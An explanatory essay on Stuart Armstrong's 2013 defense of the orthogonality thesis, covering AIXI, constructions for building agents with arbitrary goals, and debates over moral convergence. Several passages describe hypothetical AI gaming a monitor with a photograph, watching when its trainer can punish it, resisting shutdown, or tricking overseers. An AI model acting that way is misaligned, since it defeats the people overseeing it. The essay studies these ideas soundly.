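# Stuart Armstrong's 2013 defense of the orthogonality thesis

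## What is the orthogonality thesis, and which version did Armstrong defend?

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any ultimate goal, so a very intelligent machine need not be moral. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named and stated the thesis in 2012. Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom's colleague at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, defended a narrower version of it in *General Purpose Intelligence* in 2013.

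Armstrong was arguing against a widespread opinion more than against any one author. He described it at the start of a draft he posted on the forum LessWrong in 2012, also called *General purpose intelligence*: "if the AI were so smart, it would figure out the right morality", and all would be well. He was writing for philosophers, not AI programmers, and his modest aim was that people who held this opinion should have to argue for it instead of taking it as the default.

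There are serious philosophical reasons for this opinion. Moral realists think that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks or wants. If they are right, a superintelligence (an AI that exceeds the best human in all or almost all tasks) ought to be good at discovering those truths. If it is also true that nobody can fully grasp a moral truth without being moved to act on it, the superintelligence will behave well. *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (Dung, 2024) still treats this as one of two arguments for the conclusion worth taking seriously. The other is that intelligence and the ability to reason about morality depend on each other.

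Fox and Shulman (2010) had already attacked the opinion in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, which considered three ways greater intelligence might make an agent kinder. The agent might see that kindness serves its interests, it might have a lasting benevolent disposition, or it might come to value human welfare for its own sake. They judged all three insufficient or unlikely unless designers worked to bring them about. For instance, kindness serves the agent's interests only while others can monitor, punish and reward it. Humans may be unable to do that to a superintelligence, as Fox argued in a talk summarized by Cannon (2010) in *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?* Bostrom's thesis is wider than Fox and Shulman's question about benevolence, since it covers every kind of goal.

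### Bostrom's formulation

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) described intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". He meant that an agent with almost any final goal could, in principle, be almost any degree of intelligent or unintelligent.

The thesis can be pictured as a graph with intelligence on one axis and goals on the other, where each point is a possible agent. Humans occupy a small cluster. Even the political philosopher Hannah Arendt and the television comedian Benny Hill are close together on this graph, though they seem very different to us. Bostrom's examples of agents far from both are AIs whose only aim is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculate digits of pi, or maximize the number of paperclips. He thought such an AI would be easier to build than one with human-like values.

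An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal only because it serves a final goal. The paperclip maximizer, for example, would seek steel and electricity and resist being switched off, but only for the sake of paperclips. Bostrom defended a separate claim, instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue similar instrumental goals, such as resources and self-preservation. This is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, which concerns only final goals. Armstrong accepted instrumental convergence and set it aside. He noted that an AI skilled at cooperating would stop cooperating once this no longer served its purpose.

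Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", so a brilliant planner with a senseless aim still counts as intelligent. He avoided the word "rationality" because some philosophers would refuse to call an agent rational if its preferences were strange enough.

He also added caveats, which he called weak constraints. A very dim system may lack the memory to hold a very complex goal. A goal may belong to an agent only if it is connected to the agent's decision-making, and that connection may require some intelligence. A mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid might not remain intelligent for long. In a footnote he added that the thesis is about logical possibility, so it does not imply that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal would be easy in practice.

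Bostrom based his short argument for the thesis on the Humean theory of motivation, which holds that beliefs alone never move an agent to act and that some desire is also needed. If that is right, no fact a machine learns can by itself give it a new final goal. Bostrom thought the thesis could be true even if the Humean theory is wrong, and he answered several objections from moral philosophy.

John Danaher pointed out this gap within months. In *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality*, Danaher (2012) reconstructed the reasoning and found that it depended entirely on one premise, that intelligence and final goals vary independently. Bostrom answered objections to that premise but gave no formal defense of it. Danaher also questioned the caveats, asking why some goals might not be out of reach for highly intelligent minds if others are out of reach for less intelligent ones. He returned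 to the subject in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014) and found little difference between the article's arguments and those in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, published two years after the article, so the book did not fill the gap.

Armstrong cited Danaher's first post as one reason to defend the thesis explicitly. He described agents, and ways of building agents, that would combine high intelligence with a given goal, whereas Bostrom had asked what could motivate a mind. Anyone who denies the thesis then has to explain why each of Armstrong's constructions must fail.

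### Armstrong's definitions

Armstrong argued by construction, so he first had to define what he was constructing. He thought "intelligence" had too many connotations and would have preferred "efficiency", meaning the ability to solve problems effectively with limited knowledge and resources. He kept "intelligence" only because it was the established term. By his definition, an agent is intelligent if it can achieve its goals in general situations, regardless of how it works internally. An AI is any artificial algorithm that runs on some device and can achieve goals in varied situations, whether it is a neural network, an artificially evolved program, or tidy hand-written code.

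He defined levels of ability by tasks:

- A human-level AI can do any task at least as well as an average human. To keep robot bodies out of it, he allowed the list to shrink to tasks that a person can do over the internet, such as composing ironic limericks, finding the best deal on a Halloween costume or debating the role of religion in politics.
- A superhuman AI exceeds the best human in all or almost all tasks. Where no clear scale exists, as in art, most people would have to agree that its work is among the very best.

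Armstrong deliberately left understanding, consciousness and wisdom out of both definitions. "All rational beings would share one morality" sounds plausible to many people, but "all highly efficient algorithms would perform the same task" does not, and he wanted readers to consider the second claim. A moral realist can fairly reply that the definitions leave out the faculty that would have made the machine good. Armstrong would have been content with that reply, since he wrote under the draft that he hoped such a reader would come away worried that an efficient AI might not be rational.

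His test for having a goal is looser. He proposed that an agent has a goal if it achieves similar outcomes from very different starting positions. If it ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances, making ice cream is one of its goals. Armstrong called this "somewhat informal" and mentioned that a colleague, Owain Evans, was working on a rigorous definition. The test is broad enough that a thermostat passes it. It also fails to separate final goals from instrumental ones. If nearly every capable agent gathers resources, as Armstrong agreed, then nearly all of them have gathering resources as a goal under this test, whatever they ultimately want the resources for.

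### The goals he excluded

"The Orthogonality thesis, taken literally, is false," Armstrong wrote, and he gave counterexamples, including one from mathematical logic. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic has a true statement that the system itself cannot prove. An agent that reasons like such a system might want to prove the Gödel statement of the more intelligent agent it could become. Growing more intelligent would not help, because the improved agent cannot prove that statement.

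Other goals refer to intelligence more directly, such as wanting to be much less efficient or to impress people who want the agent to be much less efficient. An agent with such a goal could start at any level of intelligence but would not stay there, and it is hard to see how it could have become intelligent in the first place. Armstrong therefore excluded every goal that intrinsically refers to the agent's own intelligence.

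He also excluded goals so complex that they cripple the agent. An agent cannot function if its goal takes five planets' worth of material to describe, or if it needs twenty years each time it checks what the goal is. Goals that are too hard to achieve are still allowed. For example, an intelligent agent can have the goal of disproving a basic law of logic. It would soon realize that this amounts to proving classical logic inconsistent, which mathematicians have occasionally attempted.

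The complexity exclusion rules out more goals than it seems to. A commenter on the draft pointed out that if a goal is a ranking of all possible states of the world, there are uncountably many goals, and any notation can express only a vanishingly small share of them. "More or less any goal" must then mean more or less any goal that someone could write down. The commenter suggested claiming "upscalability" instead: if an agent with some goal is possible, a significantly more intelligent agent with the same goal is possible too. The exclusion matters little for the debate about AI, since the goals that worry people, such as maximizing paperclips, are short.

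### The two theses he defended

Armstrong defended a restricted thesis: "High-intelligence agents can exist having more or less any final goals", provided that the goals are of feasible complexity and do not refer to the agent's intelligence. Bostrom's version covered every level of intelligence. Armstrong mentioned only high intelligence because one can always make an agent less intelligent. Bostrom's point about memory shows that this step does not always work, since a less intelligent agent may be unable to hold a complex goal, but the exception matters little because the concern is about highly intelligent agents.

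Armstrong replaced Bostrom's "freely vary" with "can exist". "Freely vary" suggests a process in which an agent's intelligence can be raised without changing its goal, or its goal changed without affecting its intelligence. Armstrong thought this dynamical sense could be quite hard to define, and he did not try to prove anything about it. He argued instead that for each admissible goal, there is a possible agent that has that goal and is highly intelligent.

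This makes his claim easier to defend, since one example per goal is enough. But an opponent could accept the claim and still hold that intelligent agents with bad goals are unstable, so that any small drift in their values carries them towards the right ones. Another comment on the draft raised this possibility, and Armstrong answered that such arguments could wait until the foundations were strong.

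"Can exist" could mean that such an agent could exist in theory, or that humans could build one if they can build AI at all. Armstrong offered direct evidence for the restricted thesis in the first sense. He wrote that his results do not "prove" it for agents that we could build, though they "certainly raise its likelihood". For those agents he aimed to prove the weaker little-constraint thesis, which says that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint on what final goals an agent could have", with the same two exclusions. He thought this would keep nearly all the practical implications of the full thesis. The forum essay *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes the change of wording as a source of ambiguity.

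Later writers have sometimes claimed more than Armstrong did. *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry on Arbital, a reference site about AI alignment and mathematics, states the basic thesis much as Armstrong did, as a claim about what can exist. It then adds a strong form, on which an intelligent agent that pursues a goal involves no difficulty beyond that of computing how to achieve the goal. Armstrong's little-constraint thesis, by contrast, is compatible with some goals being much harder to instil than others.

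### From forum draft to published paper

The caution about buildable agents was new in 2013. That March, Armstrong announced that the journal *Analysis and Metaphysics* had accepted the paper for its December issue, and he posted the final text. The argument had the same structure as in the draft, but several claims were more modest.

| Subject | Draft, 2012 | Paper, 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI that we could build | "any goal" | "an extremely broad spectrum of goals" |
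| Superintelligent AI that we could build | "more or less any goals" | "extremely little constraint on the final goals" |
| The thesis for purely theoretical agents | "seems trivially true" | "seems true" |
| What would have to be unreachable to refute the thesis | "some goals" | "large categories of goals" |

The change in the last row made the thesis harder to refute. An opponent could have refuted the 2012 version by finding a few goals that no superintelligence of human design could have, but the 2013 version allowed a few exceptions. Armstrong made the change in the third row after a reader's technical correction about AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent on which the theoretical case partly relies. He also deleted a closing section on a "Bayesian" version of the thesis.

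Armstrong also added an opening list of scientists, from the humanitarian Darwin through the vindictive Newton to Shirō Ishii, whom he places among those who did real evil. He treats the list only as a "hint" that intelligence and ethics can vary independently, since hand-picked examples can support little more than that. He also added the names of people who held the opposing view. András Kornai had started from the philosopher Alan Gewirth's argument that every agent must respect the freedom and well-being of all other agents, and Mark Waser had proposed that AIs would tend towards certain moral systems.

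The paper also mentions moral realism by name, although Armstrong had said while discussing the draft that he was avoiding the term because philosophers would become defensive. He acknowledged its connection to the orthogonality thesis but declined to argue about moral realism. He wrote that no experiment can currently settle that dispute, whereas the question of which motivations people could code into an AI is mainly empirical.

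Armstrong also added a disclaimer that he had promised after a complaint on the forum. A reader had predicted that AI researchers would be unconcerned, because even if someone could perhaps build an AI with terrible goals by trying, their own approach would probably produce a benevolent one. In the disclaimer, Armstrong says that real AIs will come from particular teams using particular methods and aiming at a narrow range of possible goals, so for designers the thesis is "mainly limited to a warning" that intelligence does not guarantee good goals. In the same passage, though, he summed up his own argument as "if we could build an AI, we could build one with any goal", which is the 2012 claim he had replaced with the weaker one only a few sentences before.

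## How could a highly intelligent agent be given almost any goal?

Armstrong made his case first for ideal agents that need unlimited computing power, then for human-level AI, and finally for superintelligence. His constructions differ in a way that matters for the thesis, since some produce an agent that wants something new for its own sake, while others leave the agent's goal unchanged and use its abilities to serve a different one.

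### Ideal agents

Suppose a goal is measurable, meaning a device can check whether the world is in the desired state. An engineer can then build a signal that rewards the agent for bringing that state about and gives it nothing otherwise. Armstrong's first construction feeds this signal to AIXI, Marcus Hutter's ideal reward maximizer.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes AIXI as one side of an exchange. AIXI sends out an action, the environment sends back an observation and a reward, and the process repeats. AIXI does not know which environment it is in, so it spreads its belief over all computable ones and picks the action with the highest expected reward. The forum post *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI* gives the rule for an agent with a fixed lifetime. In slightly simpler notation, it is:

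$$a_k=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{x_k}\max_{a_{k+1}}\sum_{x_{k+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{x_m}\big[r(x_k)+\cdots+r(x_m)\big]\;\xi(x_k\ldots x_m\mid h,\,a_k\ldots a_m)$$

Here $k$ is the current step and $m$ is the last step of AIXI's life. AIXI takes action $a_k$ at step $k$ and then perceives $x_k$, which includes a reward $r(x_k)$. The history $h$ is everything AIXI has done and perceived. $\arg\max$ picks the action that makes the rest of the expression largest. Each sum runs over everything AIXI might perceive next, and each later $\max$ assumes that AIXI will again choose the best action given what it has perceived by then. The square brackets contain the total reward from step $k$ to step $m$. $\xi$ is the probability of a series of perceptions, given the history and the planned actions.

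To calculate $\xi$, AIXI treats every computer program that could be generating its perceptions as a hypothesis about the world. A program $q$ that is $\ell(q)$ bits long gets the weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so shorter programs count for more. AIXI discards programs that contradict the history. Suppose two programs remain, one 10 bits long and the other 12. The first has four times the weight of the second, so their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. AIXI has one step left and can either pull a lever or leave it alone. The first program predicts a reward of 1 for pulling it, the second predicts 0, and both predict 0.5 for leaving it alone. AIXI pulls the lever because the expected reward is 0.8, compared with 0.5 for leaving it alone.

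AIXI's rule does not depend on what the reward is for. An engineer could connect the reward to paperclips or to famine relief, and AIXI would calculate the same way.

Armstrong claimed more than this in his 2012 draft. He treated every goal as the maximization of a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome. Even a morality of strict rules fits, since the function can assign 1 if the agent always decides correctly and 0 otherwise. He then wrote that AIXI works for any utility function. A commenter answered that AIXI "can maximize only a sensory reward channel". AIXI's hypotheses are programs that predict sense data, and each may represent the world differently, so a goal has no fixed item called "paperclip" to refer to. Arbital makes the same point about AIXI-tl, a computable relative of AIXI, which would be hard to rework so that it aimed to create massive diamonds.

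Armstrong accepted the correction. The published paper is written in terms of reward signals and measurable goals, and a footnote sets aside the problems of measuring a goal. This narrows the result, because an AIXI connected to a paperclip counter aims for a high reading on the counter. The paper also adds a second ideal agent, a supercomputer outside the universe that knows the laws of physics, computes the future and advises an obedient agent inside. This second agent avoids part of the difficulty because it starts from a given description of the physical world, so its designer could at least try to define a paperclip in those terms.

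Another weakness of AIXI is that its choices depend on which universal machine runs its hypotheses. A universal machine can run any program, but the length of a program depends on the machine's language. On a different machine, the first program in the lever example might take 12 bits and the second 10. The probabilities would then swap, pulling the lever would be worth only 0.2, and AIXI would leave it alone. If AIXI had longer to live, it might pull the lever once to find out which program was right. But a badly chosen machine could give nearly all the weight to programs in which one pull ends all reward forever, and then AIXI would never pull it.

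For pure prediction, the choice of universal Turing machine changes the known bounds only by a constant, but no such theorem is known for AIXI. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter, who invented AIXI, showed that unlucky or adversarial choices make it "misbehave drastically". They concluded that this undermines all of AIXI's existing optimality properties. Armstrong had called AIXI the theoretically best reward maximizer "up to a finite constant", which no longer holds without a condition on the machine.

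Bennett's *Lies, Damned Lies, and the Orthogonality Thesis* uses the problem to attack the thesis itself. Bennett treats the universal machine as a kind of body, because it interprets everything AIXI does. Bennett argues that intelligence depends on the body and that every body is biased towards some goals over others, so intelligence and goals are not independent. The paper extends Bennett's *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2023), which called the concept of intelligent software flawed.

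The objection partly works against Bostrom's claim that intelligence and goals can "freely vary", since an agent with a fixed body may not be equally good at every goal. It barely weakens Armstrong's restricted thesis, which allows a different agent for each goal, with whatever body suits that goal. Bennett even grants that every policy can be optimal in the right body.

### The ideal designer

AIXI cannot exist in our world, and even a cut-down version may be a poor model of agents that can exist. *The Problem with AIXI*, a dialogue presenting AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's view, argues that AIXI treats its own reasoning as outside the physical world, so it cannot represent the possibility that an anvil dropped on its hardware would end its thinking.

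To get from ideal agents such as AIXI to physical ones, Armstrong imagined a super-agent with unlimited resources and some goal *G*, tasked with designing an AI that could run in our world and would accomplish *G*. The super-agent would choose the most effective design that physics allows. Armstrong argued that it doesn't matter that the super-agent couldn't exist, because the AI it designs could.

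Anyone who denies the thesis must therefore hold that for some goal *G*:

1. No efficient algorithm with goal *G* can exist in the real world.
2. A being with goal *G* and unlimited intelligence, time and resources would fail to design one.
3. A highly motivated human society would also fail, even with a million years, huge resources and great knowledge of AI.
4. A wealthy human society that was highly motivated to achieve *G* could not do so.
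5. No alien society could do so either.
6. No pattern of reinforcement learning could train an efficient agent to follow *G*.
7. No evolutionary or environmental pressure could produce such an agent.

Armstrong imagined a situation in which a society would want to build a machine with a pointless or horrible goal. A powerful and truthful being offers the society great rewards if it succeeds and threatens to destroy it if it fails. The being also promises never to use the machine, which removes the moral objection to designing it.

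Armstrong called these seven claims "extraordinarily strong", but he also said that the later ones all follow from the first, so an opponent faces one difficulty rather than seven. The super-agent searches through the designs that physics allows, and its search succeeds only if one of them pursues *G* efficiently. Assuming that it succeeds therefore assumes that such a design exists, which is the point in dispute. The thought experiment shows how much the opponent is denying, but it gives no independent evidence that the opponent is wrong. A commenter on the draft added that the denial is weaker than it looks, because the opponent need only make it about some goal, not about one picked at random. Armstrong's thesis allows a few exceptions, however, because it covers only "more or less" any goal.

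The fourth claim, that even a highly motivated human society could not achieve *G*, is the easiest to check against evidence. Armstrong thought it ran "counter to everything we know about human nature", and people under pressure have certainly organized themselves around strange projects. But he allowed agents to have impossible goals, and no society could achieve those, so the claim has to mean that the society could not even pursue *G* competently. A society working for *G* under threat can pursue it competently, but it wants *G* only as a means of survival.

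Arbital offers a better argument for the step from ideal agents to physical ones. We can already write down formulas for agents that would pursue any given goal if they had vast computing power. An opponent must therefore explain why cutting the computing power to a realistic amount would work for an agent that protects all sapient life but fail for one that makes paperclips. Arbital says there is no known reason to expect such a difference. This is still an argument from the lack of a known obstacle, but it shows where an opponent would need to look for one.

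### AI at human level

The easiest case among AIs that people could build is a program with a separate utility function. The program plans, analyzes data and calculates expected results to maximize whatever the function contains. A programmer can replace the function to give the agent a new final goal without changing its abilities. Armstrong pointed out that this works only if the function is an actual part of the program that drives its choices. Often a utility function is only an observer's summary of an agent's preferences, so there is nothing to replace. Neural networks, evolved programs and humans have no separate utility function, so he looked for methods that don't need one.

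Armstrong next argued from the range of human motives. If we can build human-level AI at all, he claimed, we can build one with a goal similar to any that a person has ever had. This follows directly if the AI is a digital copy of that person's brain. For other designs, he argued that it is likely, because evolution has already produced minds like ours and human goals are the easiest for designers to understand and imitate. His list of human types includes religious saints, serial killers, "instinctive accountants" and people who enjoyed public executions.

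This gives an AI real final goals, though not yet pure ones, since a copied serial killer would also want company and good food. Armstrong suggested pushing human goals further by rewarding the saint for ever more saintly behavior, or by running whole societies of AIs under different evolutionary pressures. He also imagined surgery on a charity worker who is obsessed with saving lives in distant countries but has no wish to meet the people saved. The surgeon would replace "saving lives" with "maximising the number of paperclips in the universe". The example works well because this worker already cares about something close to a number. But it assumes that a surgeon could find the goal and remove it without damaging anything else, and Armstrong admitted that it was "more speculative".

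### The gun wielder

One of Armstrong's constructions relies on the fact that people pursue far more things as means than as ends. Hardly anyone files papers or puts sharks into tanks for its own sake, but people will do these things for money or at gunpoint. Someone threatened with a gun will work hard at the gunman's project without becoming any less intelligent. Armstrong proposed building an AI with both roles inside it. One part is a human-level AI that values its own survival above everything else. The other is a simple monitor that checks whether the chosen goal is being met and punishes or erases the first part if it is not.

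For example, the monitor could be a camera with a program that counts paperclips and erases the planner on any day the count rises by less than 1,000. The planner would order wire, rent a bending machine and fill the room with paperclips. If the wire ran out, it would find another supplier. Armstrong's informal test looks only at outcomes, so by that test the whole system has the goal of making paperclips.

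Then the planner discovers that it can hold a photograph of a larger heap in front of the camera. The count rises and the planner survives, although nobody has made a paperclip. An agent that wanted paperclips would have no use for the photograph, but this planner wants to survive, so it will use the photograph whenever that is easier or safer than bending wire. Because the monitor only compares two numbers, the system as a whole aims at a good reading, and it makes paperclips only while that is the best way to get one. Armstrong partly concedes this when he writes that the resulting AI's goal would be anything "measurable" by the part in charge.

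An engineer can add more cameras or weigh the boxes. But Armstrong said the monitor "need not be particularly intelligent", while the planner is as clever as a person and has strong reason to look for gaps in the monitoring. *The Problem with AIXI* describes a similar failure. A trainer presses a punishment button to try to teach AIXI to avoid cliffs. AIXI notices that it is punished only when the trainer's hands are near the button, and it tests what happens at the cliff edge when they are not.

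Armstrong also suggested that if the planner is anything like a human, it might come to share the monitor's goal, as hostages sometimes come to sympathize with their captors. Its final goal would then really have changed, and the monitor would no longer be necessary. But this is a guess about one kind of mind, and the planner might instead become attached to high readings.

Arbital describes a thought experiment in which aliens credibly offer us a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip we make. We would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many. This supports one part of Armstrong's argument, that the skills that serve one goal can serve another. To get an agent that makes paperclips without pay, a designer must still build one that chooses its actions by how many paperclips they will produce.

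Some people doubt that this last step is possible. Welch (2011) criticized a proposal for agents that would pursue something other than reward, arguing that any working version must also be a reward maximizer. According to Arbital, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano was more cautious, but gave significant probability to the view that only some goals can remain stable in powerful AIs, perhaps because designers can properly supervise only goals about sense data. In that case, the fault in the gun-wielder design would be common among powerful AIs, and it might be impossible to give them paperclips themselves as a final goal.

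### Noise, anti-agents and mergers

Three further methods extend the range of goals. The crudest is to add noise by flipping some bits in an AI, then see what goals it pursues. This will probably make the AI less intelligent, so the designer restores its ability through evolution or other improvements, which may undo part of the change in its goals. The method produces new final goals but gives the designer little control over what they are.

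An anti-agent has the single goal of thwarting another agent. Vengeful people behave a little like this, and Armstrong imagined an anti-agent that would go on ruining a dead enemy's country because the enemy would have hated it. For every agent whose goal we can specify, then, we could in principle build an anti-agent. It would need to understand its target's wishes well, which would be easy if the target were a paperclip maximizer and hard if it were a person.

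The last method merges two AIs, which negotiate a joint objective and how much weight each part gets. Armstrong expected little loss of intelligence, since committees of two can work very well, especially if disagreement carries an automatic penalty. The merger creates a new final goal only if the two AIs rewrite themselves around the joint objective. If they just strike a bargain and keep their old goals, the joint objective is only a means to those goals.

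Armstrong admitted that all this might not cover every goal, but he thought it would "nearly certainly" produce a human-level AI with any goal a human can comprehend.

### Adding superhuman ability

Armstrong thinks the thesis is most vulnerable for superintelligence, because the process that produces a superintelligence might be unable to produce one with certain goals. His best reply uses an oracle, a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world, including what would follow from an action. He connects it to a human-level AI that already has goal *G*. The human-level AI asks the oracle what each action would lead to and takes the one that best serves *G*.

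Suppose there are three possible actions, and the oracle gives these invented predictions:

| Action | Paperclips made within a year | Lives saved within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Buy a wire factory | 40 million | 0 |
| License a faster bending machine | 600 million | 0 |
| Pay for mosquito nets | 0 | 900 |

Two human-level AIs with different goals can use the same oracle and get the same answers. The one that wants paperclips licenses the machine, and the one that wants to save lives pays for the nets. Neither needs to change the oracle's goals, if it has any, because the oracle only predicts what would happen and each AI acts on its own final goal.

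This design also avoids the problem with the photograph. If the AI asks how many paperclips will exist, rather than what a counter will show, the oracle will report that holding up a photograph produces none. The method suits goals that are easy to put into a question, such as "How many paperclips?" A question like "Will people flourish?" leaves the oracle to guess which of countless consequences matter.

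Perfect foresight alone would not make the human-level AI superintelligent, because it has to think of an action before it can ask about it, and the best plan may never occur to it. It can narrow the gap by asking about thousands of options, or by asking what would happen if it followed a certain research program. Armstrong's more general answer was that any superintelligence must be able to design actions, predict their results and choose among them. Denying the thesis, he argued, means claiming that only AIs with certain goals can have this general skill, and that they would lose it if their goals changed. An opponent must therefore say that nobody can build an oracle, or at least not one that answers accurately for every questioner.

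Three other constructions use a superintelligence whose goal may be quite different from *G*, and they leave that goal unchanged. In the first, a large committee of human-level AIs, all pursuing *G*, checks everything the superintelligence does. This works only if the superintelligence cannot trick the committee. Armstrong claimed only that it would work for a moderately superhuman AI, or in a world where extra intelligence brings diminishing returns.

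Another construction relies on short-lived copies. A benevolent AI might agree to serve *G* for one day in return for something it values greatly. Its behavior that day depends only on the program and its inputs, so its owners could switch it off in the evening without giving it the reward and start a fresh copy the next morning. Armstrong argued that an opponent must explain why a program can perform certain actions if it will run tomorrow but not if it will stop. The answer might be that the AI suspects a trick, in which case the owners would have to deceive a superintelligence every day.

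Armstrong also proposed an AI whose goals concern only a fictional world, such as a game that people control. They could offer it changes in the game in exchange for advice about the real world. The AI would then help with *G*, at least until it realized that control of the real computer would give it control of the game. Armstrong conceded that this idea and the short-lived copies "may or may not work", but replied that an opponent of the thesis has to rule out every such method, including those that nobody has thought of yet.

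In a footnote, Armstrong offers an alternative for readers who believe that all AIs above a certain level of intelligence must come to share the same motives. They could imagine a "superorganism", a society of closely linked AIs that each stay below that level but together form the highly intelligent agent. Its members could have *G* as their own final goal from the start, through the methods for human-level AI, so nobody would have to bribe or deceive them. But many lesser minds may not be able to equal one much greater mind at every task. A thousand average mathematicians, for example, may never find a proof that one exceptional mathematician would.

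## Would highly intelligent agents come to share one morality?

Most of these constructions would fail if every sufficiently intelligent agent worked out what is right and then did it. Gewirth tried to show that agency alone commits an agent to morality. He argued that an agent that acts for a purpose thinks the purpose worth pursuing. It cannot pursue anything without some freedom and well-being, so it must claim a right to both. It can base that claim only on being an agent with purposes, and every other agent has the same basis. To be consistent, it must respect the freedom and well-being of other agents.

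Gewirth called this requirement the Principle of Generic Consistency, and Kornai used it as a starting point for thinking about AI. It is attractive in that role because it needs only a machine that has purposes and avoids contradicting itself, without relying on sympathy or a human upbringing. A more intelligent machine should also be better at noticing contradictions.

The weak step is from needing freedom to claiming a right to it. A paperclip maximizer needs electricity and will resist losing it, but it need not believe that anyone ought to supply it. If it never claims a right, it does not contradict itself by diverting a hospital's electricity to its wire factory.

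The other argument for the same conclusion comes from moral realists, who hold that a superintelligence would discover moral truths and be motivated by them. Danaher treated this as one version of a broader "motivating belief objection", in a passage reproduced in *Superintelligence 9*, a 2014 post for a reading group on Bostrom's book. The objection is that if some true beliefs, moral or not, motivate anyone who holds them, a superintelligence's knowledge would give it certain goals and rule out others. Danaher was inclined to accept some version of the objection, but thought it uncertain enough that, given the risks, people should proceed as if the orthogonality thesis were true.

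Human experience also gives the opposing view some appeal. *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, opens with a remark by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that anyone who accepts the thesis in practice must stop regarding education and knowledge "as instruments for moral betterment". But education works on people who already care about others to some degree, so it can improve their conduct without having the same effect on every possible mind.

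### Which moral views contradict the thesis?

Armstrong set moral realism aside partly because no experiment could settle it, and partly because he hoped that studying artificial systems would show which kinds of agents moral arguments can influence. Nobody expects the trigger of a cruise missile to block detonation because people will die, and he asked whether an "ultra-smart bomb" would behave any differently. In the discussion of his draft, he admitted that he had tried to argue the realists' side and failed, because their position made no sense to him.

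Bostrom engaged with it more directly. He described three ways in which the orthogonality thesis could be true even if beliefs can motivate by themselves:

- An agent may have a standing desire strong enough to override whatever its beliefs move it to do. Danaher expected a staunch realist to reply that moral beliefs would be stronger still.
- High intelligence may not bring the motivating beliefs with it. An agent can be excellent at getting what it wants while missing truths that make no difference to getting it. Danaher thought this claim harder to defeat.
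- Someone may be able to build a system so alien that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire, but which still pursues a given goal. Danaher found such a system hard to imagine.

Bostrom also considered the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains, except those on Tuesdays. The man would rather suffer agony next Tuesday than a mild headache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom could agree and still call the man intelligent, because by intelligence he meant skill at planning, and the man plans flawlessly. He might book a painful operation for Tuesday, compare surgeons and arrive on time. Similarly, an agent might plan superbly but lack a faculty it needs to understand moral facts fully.

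The thesis therefore conflicts with less of moral philosophy than one might expect. Moral realism by itself is compatible with it, since a moral truth could exist without motivating everyone who learns of it. So is the usual form of moral internalism, which holds that when I call an act right, part of what I mean is that it motivates me. What Arbital calls "universalist moral internalism" does contradict the thesis, because it holds that what is right must motivate any mind that understands it. Even against this view, Bostrom's replies still apply unless high intelligence guarantees that understanding and the resulting motivation is strong enough to override other motives.

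The thesis also does not require relativism, the view that no morality is better justified than any other. A paperclip maximizer chooses by working out how many paperclips each action would produce, which is a factual question. It never considers whether paperclips are worth making, so its behavior is not evidence about what is worth making.

### Why should goals converge?

Someone can reject the orthogonality thesis without thinking that all superintelligences would be moral. Armstrong distinguished two claims that oppose the thesis. The incompleteness thesis is that there are "large categories of goals" that no superintelligence we design could have. The convergence thesis is that every superintelligence we design would have one of a small set of goals, a set smaller than the present range of human motives.

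Incompleteness is enough to refute the orthogonality thesis, but it gives little reason to expect AI to be moral. If people could build only superintelligences that care about their own sensor readings, incompleteness would be true, yet none of those machines would care about people. Those who expect AI to become moral need superintelligences to converge on the right goal.

Armstrong repeated an online commenter's question about how good a chess computer must become before it "started feeding the hungry". The question is a fair reply to anyone who thinks any kind of skill leads to charity. But a chess program has no information about hunger, and people who believe in moral convergence are usually thinking of machines that understand the world in general.

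His main argument was that convergence requires all of the following to be true for the vast majority of goals *G*:

1. A superintelligence with goal *G* is possible.
2. Some entity has goal *G* and is capable of building a superintelligence.
3. Every attempt by that entity to build a superintelligence with goal *G* fails, and the machine's goals converge on something else.
4. This happens even if the entity knows about the convergence and tries to avoid it.
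5. An entity with goal *G* that improves its own intelligence in steps cannot keep *G* as it does so.

The ideas that a superintelligence is possible and that someone would want to build it come from Armstrong's own earlier arguments, which a believer in convergence need not accept. The list's claim that every attempt fails is more telling. Armstrong found this very unlikely because the designers would be working to prevent failure. Designers with immoral goals, for instance, would program their AI not to care about morality and use every trick they knew to stop its goals from drifting.

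Failure alone would not be surprising. Armstrong noted that programmers often put in exactly the goals they intended, only to realize later that these were not what they wanted. But that does not explain why all the failures would produce the same goals. He asked, "why not divergence?" Accidents and faulty work should leave AIs with a wider range of goals than their designers aimed for.

This is a good answer to people who infer convergence from the difficulty of controlling AI. A moral realist can still argue for convergence. Astronomers who start with different theories come to agree because they study the same planets, and agents that study the same moral truths might come to agree too. But agreement about morality would bring their goals together only if learning a moral truth changes what an agent wants, so the realist still needs universalist internalism.

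Armstrong thought his argument was weaker against incompleteness, since it is more plausible that some types of goals are unreachable than that nearly all are.

### Do agents keep their goals?

The argument against convergence assumes that agents try to preserve their goals. Arbital illustrates the reason with a pill that would make Gandhi want to kill people. Gandhi refuses the pill because he does not want anyone to die and knows that he would kill people after taking it. A paperclip maximizer would likewise refuse to become benevolent, because it would then make fewer paperclips.

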